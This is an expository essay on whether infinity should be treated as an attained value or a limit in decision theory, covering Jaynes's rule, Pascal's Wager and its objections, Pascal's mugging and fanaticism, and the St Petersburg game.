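# Infinity as an Attainable Value or an Unattainable Limit in Decision Theory

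## Expected utility and the two meanings of infinity

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between options whose results are uncertain. Its standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, the average of how good the possible results are, weighted by their probabilities. The rule causes little trouble when everything in the problem is finite. Infinity arises when a result has no finite value, a gamble has infinitely many prizes, the list of options never ends, or the agent has infinitely many choices to make or an unending future to plan for.

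In such a problem, an agent can treat infinity as completed, meaning a value or collection that already exists and can enter a calculation directly. Or the agent can treat it as a limit, by solving larger and larger finite versions of the problem and seeing what the answers tend toward. These two approaches often lead to different choices, and many of the best-known puzzles about infinite decisions depend on that difference.

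### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice by its acts, by the states of the world that the agent does not control, and by the outcomes that acts and states produce together. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o) is its probability if the agent does A.

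The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains (utility 5). Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

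If the utilities are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes keep the same order, but the advice reverses. Leaving the umbrella now has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The calculation therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not only on their order. Infinite utility first causes difficulty here, because it places an outcome above every finite one but does not determine how that outcome compares with another infinite one.

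### Limits, suprema and the extended real line

A sequence of numbers has the limit L if, for every positive number ε, however small, all the terms after some position lie within ε of L. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, … has the limit 1, although none of its terms equals 1. The definition uses only finite positions and finite distances.

The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … has no limit because it keeps alternating between 1 and 0. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no limit among the real numbers either, but mathematicians say that it "tends to infinity", meaning that for any finite number M, every term from some position on is greater than M. This definition, too, refers only to finite numbers.

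An infinite sum is the limit of its running totals, if they have one. The expected utility of a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes is such a sum, and its value can depend on the order in which the terms are added. For example, the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, but by the Riemann rearrangement theorem the same terms in a different order can add up to any number. If all the terms are positive, the order makes no difference.

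The supremum of a set of values is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. Unlike the maximum, which is the set's largest member, the supremum need not belong to the set. The values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … have the supremum 1 and no maximum. A finite set of numbers always has a maximum, so in a decision problem with finitely many options, some option is at least as good as every other. With infinitely many options there may be no such option, in which case an agent cannot choose the best one.

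To use infinity as a value, one has to add it to the number system. The simplest way is to use the extended real line, which consists of the real numbers together with plus infinity and minus infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) sets out its arithmetic. Adding or subtracting a finite number leaves infinity unchanged, as does adding infinity or multiplying by a positive number. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the sign. Adding a bonus to an infinitely good option therefore does not improve it, and a 1 per cent chance of an infinite value has the same expected utility as a 99 per cent chance.

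Infinity minus infinity is undefined on this line because knowing that two quantities both tend to infinity does not determine the limit of their difference. As n grows through the whole numbers, both parts of each of the differences n − n, (n + 2) − n and n² − n tend to infinity, but the differences tend to 0, 2 and infinity respectively. Allowing the subtraction would also lead to a contradiction, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity, and subtracting infinity from both sides would give 1 = 0. Zero times infinity and infinity divided by infinity are undefined for similar reasons.

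The extended real line leaves infinity minus infinity undefined. This is a serious problem for decision theory, because comparing two options amounts to checking whether the difference between their expected utilities is positive. If both expected utilities are the same infinity, that difference is undefined, and the options can at most be ranked as tied. An option with some chance of plus infinity and some chance of minus infinity has no expected utility. Richer systems, such as the hyperreal numbers, include infinite numbers that can be subtracted because they obey ordinary arithmetic.

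### Potential and actual infinity

The two treatments reflect an old dispute in the philosophy of mathematics. Aristotle held that the infinite exists only potentially. A geometer can always divide a line further, but after any number of cuts there are only finitely many pieces. An actual infinity would be the result of all the cuts, present together, and on the traditional reading Aristotle thought this was impossible.

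Linnebo and Shapiro (2019), in *Actual and Potential Infinity*, use the notions of possibility and necessity to make the contrast precise. Someone who thinks the whole numbers are actually infinite holds that every number has a successor. Someone who thinks they are only potentially infinite holds that, necessarily, any number that exists could have a successor, but that it is impossible for every number to have one already.

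Most mathematicians sided with Aristotle until the nineteenth century. Leibniz wrote that saying there are infinitely many terms means that there are more than any specific number, not that there is a specific infinite number of them. In an 1831 letter to Heinrich Schumacher, Carl Friedrich Gauss protested against the use of infinite magnitude "as something accomplished". He considered infinity a figure of speech that properly meant a limit.

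Georg Cantor, who founded the theory of infinite sets, took the opposite view. *Cantor's Philosophical Writing* distinguishes the "improper" infinite, a variable quantity that grows beyond all bounds but always remains finite, from the "proper" infinite, which is fully determinate. Cantor argued that the improper kind depends on the proper kind. Thomas-Bolduc (2014) describes this reasoning as the "domain principle": a series that can always increase must have a domain into which it increases. If that domain could itself only grow, it would need a further domain, so some domain must be complete. Linnebo and Shapiro judge that Cantor's outlook is now dominant.

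The success of actual infinity in mathematics does not settle whether infinity is an attainable value in decision theory. A person can accept that the set of all whole numbers exists as a complete whole and still doubt that any outcome is infinitely good. Cantor's argument, if it is sound, shows that a growing series of finite prizes requires a complete range of finite numbers, but it does not show that there is an infinite prize at the end of that range.

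### Jaynes's rule

The physicist E. T. Jaynes turned Gauss's protest into a rule in *Paradoxes of probability theory* (Jaynes, 2003), a chapter of his posthumous textbook that has Gauss's letter as its epigraph. The rule is that "passage to a limit should always be the last operation, not the first." Jaynes does all the arithmetic on expressions with a finite number n of terms, and only then looks at how the results behave as n grows.

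Cancelling infinitely many terms at once can give a false sum. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. Let s(n) be the sum of its first n terms, with s(0) = 0. The nth term then equals (s(n) − 7) − (s(n−1) − 7). If we write the whole infinite series this way, every bracket seems to cancel with another except −(s(0) − 7), which equals 7. The series therefore appears to add up to 7, and we could get any other number by using it in place of 7. If we stop after n terms, (s(n) − 7) − (s(0) − 7) remains. This equals s(n), which tends to the correct sum, 1.

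Jaynes's main example is a probability problem. We pick a cell uniformly at random from a rectangular array with M columns and N rows, and want to find the probability that its column number i is less than its row number j.

In a grid with 5 columns (i) and 7 rows (j), j exceeds i in six cells of column 1, five of column 2, and four, three and two of the remaining columns. That is 20 of the 35 cells, so the probability that j exceeds i is 4/7. Averaging the probabilities within each column (6/7, 5/7, 4/7, 3/7 and 2/7) also gives 4/7, as does averaging those within each row (0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5, 1 and 1). The two averages must agree because both are taken over the same cells.

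Suppose instead that the array is infinite from the start. In any column i, only finitely many cells have a row number j that does not exceed i, and infinitely many have a larger one. So the probability that i is less than j seems to be 1 in every column, and hence 1 overall. But in any row j, only finitely many cells have a column number i smaller than j, and infinitely many do not, so the same probability seems to be 0 in every row, and hence 0 overall.

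If the limit comes last, no conflict arises. For a finite array the exact probability is (2N − M − 1)/2N when M is at most N, and (N − 1)/2M when M is at least N. As both numbers grow, the result depends only on the shape of the array, the ratio M/N:

| M/N | Limit of the probability that i is less than j |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 5/7 | 9/14 (about 0.64) |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |

The answers 1 and 0 are the extreme cases. Holding the number of columns fixed while the number of rows increases without end gives 1, and doing the reverse gives 0. Jaynes argues that starting with the infinite array discards the ratio, which determines the answer.

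Suppose an agent can buy a ticket for 0.6 units of utility that pays 1 unit if i is less than j. On the 5 by 7 array the ticket is worth about 0.57, so the agent should refuse it. On the 10 by 14 array it is worth 17/28, about 0.61, and on larger arrays of the same shape it is worth slightly more, so the agent should buy it in all these cases. On the infinite array, the agent would buy at any price below 1 when reasoning by columns, but refuse at any price above 0 when reasoning by rows.

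In the preface to his textbook *Probability Theory* (1995), Jaynes turns the rule into a claim about what infinite sets are. He holds that, at least within probability theory, an infinite set has no mathematical properties until someone specifies the limiting process that generates it from finite sets. For example, the probability that a whole number is even depends on the order in which the numbers are counted. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, …, the share of even numbers tends to 1/2. The order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, which takes two odd numbers for each even one, also includes every number exactly once, but the share tends to 1/3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, later extended the rule from probabilities to infinite sequences of choices.

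### Objections to the rule

Many mathematicians would say that the rule guards against mistakes that their definitions already prevent. Benfield argues in a blog post on the textbook that limits have an exact definition, that the parlour trick violates it, and that any student of analysis can see where. Mathematicians developed measure theory, the standard modern foundation of probability, to calculate consistently with infinite sets, and they don't need a maxim about the order of operations.

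Standard probability theory does not allow every cell of an infinite array to have the same probability. Under its axiom of countable additivity, the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. If every cell had probability zero, the total would be zero, and if every cell had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. The total must be 1, so no such distribution exists and the puzzle about rows and columns does not arise. The theory does allow infinite sets, however. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on over all the whole numbers add up to 1, and one can calculate with them directly, without cutting the list off at a finite point.

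Jaynes would have agreed with half of this. His chapter treats countable additivity as a roundabout way of ruling out equal chances on an infinite set, in the spirit of Gauss. It mainly criticizes the school of Bruno de Finetti, who gave up countable additivity so that a lottery with one ticket for each whole number could be fair. Each ticket then has probability 0, though some ticket is certain to win. De Finetti's followers regard the conflict between an overall probability and the probabilities within rows or columns as real, and they have proved theorems about it. The rule is therefore one of several consistent ways to avoid the contradiction, and its success doesn't prove that completed infinities are illegitimate.

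One can also accept the rule but object that it doesn't specify which limit to take. In *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, Wallstrom (2007) finds that both sides in a long dispute between Jaynes and three statisticians agreed to treat infinite quantities as limits of finite ones, but reached incompatible results because there is more than one way to define a limit.

An example that Wallstrom takes from the statistician Mervyn Stone shows how this can happen. Someone wants to estimate an unknown quantity from a single measurement x, whose error follows a bell curve with variance 1. The person's beliefs before measuring favour larger values, weighting each in proportion to e raised to the power a times the value, where a is a fixed number. These weights have an infinite total, so they are not a genuine probability distribution. Following the rule, we replace them with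 a sequence of genuine distributions, the nth being a bell curve with centre a × n and variance n. Each gives an ordinary best estimate. If x is held fixed while n grows, these estimates tend to x + a. But under the nth distribution the measurement is likely to land near a × n, which moves further and further from any fixed x. If we instead look for the formula that stays close to these estimates on average, over the measurements each distribution leads us to expect, the estimate is x.

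Both calculations take the limit last, yet their results differ by a, however large n becomes. Wallstrom concludes that Jaynes's preference for holding x fixed is an assumption that the rules of probability do not supply. This objection is more fundamental than Benfield's, since better definitions do not remove it. The definition of a limit determines whether a given sequence of finite cases converges, but not which sequence represents the infinite problem. The same difficulty arises with Jaynes's own array, because the words "an infinite array" give no reason to choose the ratio 5/7 over the ratio 2.

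### Preference in the limit

To apply the limit treatment to choices, we put a cut-off N on the problem, such as a largest prize, a greatest number of coin tosses or a last day, and compare the options at each cut-off. Option A is *preferred in the limit* to option B if A is better at every cut-off beyond some finite one. If the array keeps the proportion 5 to 7, buying the ticket at a price of 0.6 is preferred in the limit to refusing it. If the array grows as a square, the ticket is worth less than 1/2 at every cut-off, so refusing it is preferred in the limit.

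An option can be preferred in the limit without having the higher limit. Suppose A is worth N + 1 at cut-off N and B is worth N. A is better by 1 at every cut-off, so it is preferred in the limit. But both values tend to infinity, and an agent who assigns each option the completed value infinity will regard them as equally good. The limits can also be finite. If A is worth 1/N and B is worth 0, A is better at every cut-off, but both values tend to 0.

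The criterion fails to rank two options if they keep overtaking each other for ever as the cut-off rises. The ranking can also depend on how the cut-off works. If B's bound rises twice as fast as A's, so that B is worth 2N when A is worth N + 1, then B ranks higher. Some problems have a clearly natural cut-off, such as the number of days so far. In others, whoever applies the criterion has to defend their choice of cut-off, as Wallstrom's argument would require.

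### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on infinite decisions apply the word "infinite" to outcomes, expectations and sets, and an argument about one may not apply to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces these uses to three assumptions of ordinary decision theory, each of which can be dropped separately: that utilities are finite, that there are finitely many states of the world, and that there are finitely many possible actions.

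An infinitely good outcome is a single outcome with a utility of plus infinity, whereas in the standard theory utilities are real numbers. *Infinity in ethics* (Vallentyne and Rubio 2019) distinguishes two kinds of infinite value. One thing may have infinite value by itself, or infinitely many things may each have finite value and add up to an infinite total, as with an endless run of good days.

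A gamble can have infinite expected utility even if every possible outcome has finite utility. One example is a gamble that pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility contributes 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows past every finite number. Conversely, any positive probability of an infinitely good outcome makes the expected utility infinite, provided there is no chance of an infinitely bad one.

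A decision problem can have infinitely many options or steps even when every value in it is small. Suppose an agent may choose any one of infinitely many options, worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Every option is worth less than 1, and no expectation is infinite, yet for each option there is a better one. Rejecting infinite utilities, or capping how much any outcome can be worth, does not by itself solve this problem, because the values of these options are already finite and bounded.

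## A single outcome of infinite value

In the simplest decision problems involving infinity, one outcome is infinitely good and everything else is finite. The standard example is Pascal's Wager, which comes from the notes the French mathematician Blaise Pascal left unfinished at his death in 1662. Pascal argues that people who cannot tell whether God exists should bet that he does, because they stake something finite for a chance of an infinitely happy life.

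Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets the argument out as a table of utilities:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f2 |
| Wager against God | f1 | f3 |

Here f1, f2 and f3 can be any finite numbers. To wager for God is to take up a way of life that fosters belief, and anyone who does not do so counts as wagering against. If p is the agent's probability that God exists, then on the extended real line

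EU(wager for God) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f2 = ∞,

EU(wager against God) = p × f1 + (1 − p) × f3.

The second value is finite, so an agent who maximises expected utility should wager for God whether p is one half or one in a billion. Pascal therefore only has to persuade his readers that God's existence deserves some positive probability. The argument doesn't apply to strict atheists, who give God's existence probability zero. Writers on the Wager usually stipulate that 0 × ∞, which is otherwise undefined on the extended real line, equals 0, so both acts have finite values for these atheists.

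The size of the probability makes no difference because any positive chance of an infinite value has the same expected utility. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey objected that an agent should prefer a 0.99 probability of heaven to a 0.01 probability. The expected utility also jumps from finite to infinite as soon as the probability rises above zero, which violates the continuity axiom of standard decision theory.

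### Every act ties with wagering

Antony Duff used this feature to object to Pascal in a 1986 article, and Hájek later did the same. Suppose you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity plus half of a finite value is infinity, so tossing the coin has the same expected utility as wagering outright. The same is true if you wager only if a die lands on six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies, because they leave the choice between two acts to chance.

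Almost anything a person does works like a mixed strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives the example of someone who ignores the argument and goes out for a hamburger. This person has some small chance of wagering for God anyway, and that chance times infinity is infinity. Even people who try their hardest to avoid belief should allow some chance that they will fail. Only an act that left no chance of wagering would have a lower expected utility, and Hájek doubts that any such act is available to a rational agent.

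Hájek concludes that the Wager is invalid because someone can grant all of Pascal's premises and still have no more reason to wager than to eat the hamburger. Doubting the premises doesn't avoid the problem. Even if you give Pascal's account of the decision a probability of only one in a thousand, all your acts have the same infinite expected value, because a thousandth of infinity is still infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

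### Attempts to break the tie

George Schlesinger, a defender of the Wager, proposed an extra rule that when expected utilities are infinite, one should choose the act that makes the prize most probable. Wagering outright then beats tossing a coin, and tossing a coin beats the hamburger. The blog post *Common objections to Pascal’s wager* (2012) answers the objection in the same way. Hájek finds the rule plausible on its face, but notes that it is an addition to Pascal's argument. Expected utility alone ranks the three acts equally, so the extra rule is needed to break the tie.

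Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, tries to defend Pascal without an extra rule. Suppose you toss the coin and it lands tails. Your expected utility was infinite before the toss, but now you are back where you started, an unbeliever with no prospect of heaven. If it made sense to toss the coin the first time, it makes sense to toss it again. With probability 1, it will land heads after some finite number of tosses, and you will wager. Monton argues that since you can foresee this, you may as well wager now.

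Hájek claimed in an endnote that the agent's expectation stays infinite even after the coin lands tails, because whatever the agent does next may still lead to belief. Monton replies that a chance event changes what a plan is worth. A ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it loses. That is true of the ticket, but Hájek's point concerns the other ways the agent might come to believe. Monton concedes that his argument gives no reason to wager to people who might come to believe without trying, so it answers the coin example but not the hamburger example.

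Robertson (2012) found a sequence of gambles that Monton's argument does not cover. The agent rolls a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then one with 16, and so on, and wagers for God on the first roll that lands on 1. The chance of failing on every one of the first n rolls is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (n + 2)/(2n + 2),

which tends to 1/2. Each roll has infinite expected utility when the agent makes it, but half the time the agent never wagers. Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealised agent could roll dice at uncountably many moments within any stretch of time, and would then wager with probability 1. They admit that nobody could do this, but hold that real agents should do what the idealised agent would end up doing. By this stage the defence relies on an uncountable infinity of dice to show that a certainty of wagering is better than an even chance of it.

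### A finite prize that grows

We need none of this if we replace the infinite prize with a finite prize N and let N grow. Suppose that p is 0.01, the other outcomes are worth 0, and someone who goes out for a hamburger has a one in a thousand chance of later wagering for God.

| Act | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion | Completed infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager outright | 10,000 | 10 million | ∞ |
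| Toss a coin | 5,000 | 5 million | ∞ |
| Roll a six-sided die | about 1,667 | about 1.67 million | ∞ |
| Have a hamburger | 10 | 10,000 | ∞ |

At every cut-off, wagering outright is worth twice as much as tossing the coin, and the gap between them, 0.005 × N, grows without bound. Both values tend to infinity, but the agent never has to compare two infinities. Treating infinity as a limit therefore restores the order in which almost everyone would rank the four acts, which all tie when infinity is treated as an attained value.

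If the other outcomes are not worth 0, N may have to be larger before the order appears. Wagering outright beats wagering against God once N exceeds f1 + (f3 − f2) × (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.01, f1 = f2 = 0 and f3 = 10, the threshold is 990. The coin toss is worth the average of the two pure acts, so wagering outright overtakes it at the same value of N.

Rolling Robertson's dice is worth half as much as wagering outright, since it leads to wagering half the time. The method also handles a case that Monton left open. An agent might decide to remain an unbeliever for 50 years and then wager. With an infinite prize, this plan has infinite expected utility provided there is some chance of living that long. If that chance is 0.6 and N is a million, waiting is worth 6,000 and wagering now is worth 10,000. Any pleasures of 50 years of unbelief are finite, so a large enough prize outweighs them.

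### Rival gods

Denis Diderot, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, objected that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. Suppose there are two possible gods, each of whom gives an infinite reward only to their own believers. Belief in either has infinite expected utility, even if one god is much more probable than the other. Rivals are easy to invent. James Cargile described, for each real number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity. The rival need not be a god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* suggests machines that dispense infinite pleasure.

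If the prize has a finite value N, belief in the more probable god has the higher expected value. If god A has probability 0.03 and god B has probability 0.01, belief in A is worth 0.03 × N and belief in B is worth 0.01 × N. If the two gods are equally probable and offer equal prizes, the two beliefs are worth the same for every finite N, and an agent really has no reason to prefer one to the other.

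Infinite punishments cause a worse problem than a tie. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, consider two religions that each promise infinite happiness to their own followers and infinite misery to everyone else. A believer in either has some chance of plus infinity and some chance of minus infinity, so the expected utility of belief is undefined. Unbelief has an expected utility of minus infinity, which seems to rule it out. But unknown laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain, a possibility Jackson and Rogers take from Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober. If that possibility has any positive probability, the expected utility of unbelief is undefined too.

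Undefined values are a worse problem than a tie among all acts, because the agent cannot compare the acts even to establish that none is better. The problem also affects ordinary decisions, because even a trip to the hamburger stand carries some chance of each infinite result. Schlesinger's rule does not help, since it applies only to ties between infinite expectations and these acts have no expectations.

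Finite cut-offs also remove the paralysis. In one example, a correct choice is worth N and an incorrect one is worth −N. God A has probability 0.03, god B 0.01, and the atheists' afterlife 0.005, with no afterlife in the remaining cases.

| Choice | Expected utility | At N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in A | (0.03 − 0.01 − 0.005) × N | 15,000 |
| Believe in B | (0.01 − 0.03 − 0.005) × N | −25,000 |
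| Believe in neither | (0.005 − 0.03 − 0.01) × N | −35,000 |

The ranking is the same at every cut-off, and it follows the probabilities only because all the rewards and punishments grow at the same rate. If B's punishment were ten times as severe as the others, −10N, belief in A would be worth −0.075 × N and belief in B would still be worth −0.025 × N, so the agent should choose B. The terms "infinite reward" and "infinite punishment" don't specify these proportions, just as "an infinite array" didn't specify the shape of Jaynes's array.

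### Heaven one day at a time

Jackson and Rogers supply a suitable cut-off by assuming that a person can be happy for an infinite time but can feel only a finite amount of happiness at any moment. The natural finite version of heaven is then the same heaven for a limited time, and we can compare options as that time grows.

Their example is a choice between two heavens, one as pleasant as a decent meal and the other as joyful as a wedding day. If the first gives 1 unit of utility a day and the second gives 100, both give infinite utility over eternity, but the second gives 100 times as much over any finite number of days. Schlesinger's rule doesn't account for this difference. Under the rule, a 0.02 probability of the mild heaven is better than a 0.01 probability of the ecstatic one because the mild heaven is more probable. After D days, however, the expected utility of the mild option is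 0.02 × D, while that of the ecstatic option is 0.01 × 100 × D, or D.

The choice can change several times as the time horizon grows. Jackson and Rogers imagine Peter choosing between eight simplified worldviews, with invented figures. He gives atheism a probability of 0.5, with a reward that lasts only 100 years. A view loosely based on Plato (0.1) has an afterlife of 10,000 years, and a version of Buddhism (0.1) has one of 100 trillion years. The other five have endless afterlives. One of these, with probability 0.2, saves everyone whatever they believe. Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam have 0.03 each, and Christianity has 0.01. Peter gets 10 units of pleasure a year if his belief is correct and usually 10 units of pain a year if it is incorrect, or 20 if Islam or Christianity is true.

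| Length of time counted | Worldview with the highest expected utility |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 years | Atheism |
| 10,000 years | Plato's and Buddhism, tied |
| 100 trillion years | Buddhism |
| More than about 222 trillion years | Islam |

Islam ranks first in the limit because no other view with endless punishments for outsiders has a higher probability, and its punishment is harsher than those of Mormonism and Hinduism. With other figures, another view would rank first. In general, only endless rewards and punishments affect the final ranking. Peter thinks atheism is by far the most probable view, but this does not affect which option is preferred in the limit. He would choose differently if he counted only the first million years, so choosing what is preferred in the limit is not the same as choosing by any particular finite horizon.

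The method has gaps. If a heaven's daily pleasures follow no pattern, the ratio may have no limit. Nor can anyone list every possible god. Jackson and Rogers reply that every decision table leaves some possibilities out. That is fair, but leaving out an improbable possibility normally changes an expected utility only slightly, whereas leaving out an improbable god with a sufficiently severe hell can reverse the ranking.

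### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek asks whether any repaired version could still be Pascal's argument. The reward would have to outweigh every earthly stake at any positive probability, and a smaller chance of the reward would have to have a smaller expected utility. He builds four versions that he thinks meet both conditions. One uses an infinite number that is larger than its own half, taken from a richer number system of the same kind as the hyperreals. Another gives each life an earthly value and a heavenly value, and any gain in heavenly value outweighs any loss in earthly value. A third measures an endless life by its long-run average happiness per day, so that heaven scores 1 and a finite life followed by nothing scores 0.

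The remaining version uses only finite utilities. Only finitely many people will ever live, so among those who give God's existence a positive probability, someone gives it the lowest. A finite prize large enough to persuade this person will persuade all the others. If that lowest probability is one in a trillion and wagering means giving up 100 units of utility, any prize above 100 trillion units is enough.

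In each version the conclusion follows from the premises, but something could be better than salvation. A prize of N + 1 is better than N, and a heaven with an average of 2 is better than one with an average of 1. Pascal held that salvation is the best thing possible, and wrote that adding one to infinity "adds nothing to it". Hájek therefore poses a dilemma. If nothing can increase the value of salvation, and multiplying it by any positive probability leaves it the same, as with ∞, then the coin toss ties with the wager. If addition and multiplication both change the value, the tie disappears, but salvation is no longer the best thing possible. Pascal needs a value that stays the same under addition but falls when multiplied by 1/2, and Hájek sees no prospect of finding one.

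Defenders of the Wager mostly give up the theology. Jackson and Rogers say they care whether possible infinite rewards should guide choice, not whether Pascal would have accepted their version. Hájek and Jackson, who take opposite sides in this dispute, survey the replies together in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Michael Rota suggests that salvation may be the best thing possible for human beings as they are, even if greater goods are conceivable. Sylvia Wenmackers points out that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any reward that could exist.

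The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who treats infinity as the actual value of salvation. It is less serious for the limit treatment, which never assigns salvation a value and instead ranks acts by how they compare when the prize is finite and large. That ranking does not depend on whether some prize is the greatest.

### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

The limit treatment keeps the part of Pascal's reasoning that many people find hardest to accept, namely that a large enough prize outweighs a certain benefit even when the chance of winning is tiny. Suppose a gamble pays N with probability p and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is a certain benefit worth c. The gamble is better whenever p × N > c, or equivalently N > c/p. If c is 100, the prize has to exceed 10,000 when p is 0.01, and 100 trillion when p is one in a trillion. This threshold is finite for any fixed positive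 p, so the gamble is always preferred in the limit.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment "Pascal's mugging" shows how this works with finite numbers. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Hájek and Jackson retell, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger will keep his promise is one in 10 quadrillion, so the promise has an expected value of 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day, so he hands it over.

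Philosophers call the general principle behind this result "fanaticism". According to this principle, for any finite good and any positive probability, however small, some finite prize is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than having the good for certain. The principle doesn't involve infinite value, so an agent who rejects completed infinities but accepts every finite prize, with no upper limit, is still a fanatic in this sense.

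An expected-utility maximiser can refuse the gamble at a fixed probability only if the prize's value is capped at a specific finite number. If nothing could be worth more than 10 billion units to the agent, a chance smaller than one in 10 billion is never worth giving up one unit for. Requiring only that the prize be finite is not enough, because the mugger can always name a larger number.

Nicholas Smith has proposed another way out, which is to change the decision rule and treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson report an argument by Petra Kosonen that a series of bets can lead agents who do this to a sure loss. They also cite Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who argue that the alternatives to fanaticism are extreme risk aversion or circular preferences. Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks rejecting it has worse consequences. Hájek and Jackson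 leave the question open.

### Whether the prize or the probability goes first

Both treatments favour the gamble at any fixed probability, but they support different general claims. For every positive probability, some finite prize is large enough to justify the gamble, but no single finite prize is large enough for all of them. Infinity, as a completed value, would be such a prize, which is why Pascal could address all his readers without asking how sceptical they were. Someone using finite prizes has to know the probability before choosing N.

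The order therefore matters when both quantities change. If p stays fixed while N grows, p × N tends to infinity, and it still does so if we later repeat the calculation with a smaller p. If N stays fixed while p shrinks, p × N tends to 0, and it still does so for a larger N. If both change together, the result depends on how fast each one moves. The last column compares the gamble with a certain benefit of 10:

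| Probability at cut-off N | Value of the gamble | Preferred in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 × N, tends to infinity | the gamble |
| 1/√N | √N, tends to infinity | the gamble |
| 5/N | always 5 | the certain 10 |
| 1/N² | 1/N, tends to 0 | the certain 10 |

Pascal's problem belongs in the first row. His reader considers a single hypothesis about God, with whatever probability the reader gives it, and the growing N is only a way of calculating with the reward under that hypothesis. In the mugger's case, each number he might name is a separate promise, and a promise of more happy days is harder to believe. If the agent's confidence falls faster than the number rises, as in the last row, then the larger offers are worth less than the smaller ones, and beyond some point the agent should keep the wallet. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can still win by naming a big enough number.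 Whether a rational agent's confidence must fall that fast is a question about evidence, which can't be settled by either treatment of infinity.

The same difficulty arises if the agent gives God's existence an infinitesimal probability, positive but smaller than every positive real number. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* argues that the product of an infinitesimal and ∞ must remain undefined, because there is no reason to pick any particular finite number. As the table shows, a shrinking probability times a growing prize can tend to 0, 5 or infinity. Pascal seems to have noticed this problem. Hájek points out that Pascal restricts his argument to cases with only "a finite number of chances of loss", which keeps the probability of winning above some positive real number while the prize becomes infinite.

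## Gambles with infinitely many finite prizes

The St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility even though every prize, unlike Pascal's, is finite. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, which has a chance of 1/2^n, the player wins 2^n units of utility, so each of the infinitely many possible results adds 1 to the expected utility.

An agent who maximises expected utility should pay any finite fee to play once. Most people find this absurd, because the winnings are usually small. Half of all games pay 2 units, and three quarters pay no more than 4. A player who pays 1,000 units comes out ahead only if the first nine tosses all land tails, a 1 in 512 chance.

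Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die. Gabriel Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728, and Daniel Bernoulli's discussion of it in the journal of the St Petersburg academy (1738) gave the game its name. The prizes were originally sums of money, and both Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If the utility of money is its square root, then Cramér's version, which pays 1, 2, 4, 8, … coins, is worth only about 2.9 coins. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. On the square-root rule, prizes of 4, 16, 64, … coins have utilities of 2, 4, 8, …. Modern writers therefore state the prizes in units of utility.

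### Games that stop after N tosses

Martin Peterson argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, that the paradox requires only potential infinity. The prizes have no upper limit, but each one is finite. If the coin never lands heads, which has probability 0, the player wins nothing. Denying that anything could be infinitely good therefore doesn't resolve the paradox.

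In their 2006 article *Perplexing expectations*, Alan Hájek and Harris Nover use only finite games to reach the same advice, that every finite fee is worth paying. Suppose the organisers call off the game and pay nothing if no heads has appeared by toss N. Only N results can then win a prize, and each adds 1 to the expected value, so the stopped game is worth exactly N. The full game pays the same if heads appears by toss N and more if it appears later, so by dominance it is worth more than N. This holds for every N, so the full game is worth more than any finite fee. If the fee is 100, for example, a game that stops after 101 tosses is already worth more than the fee, and the full game is worth more still.

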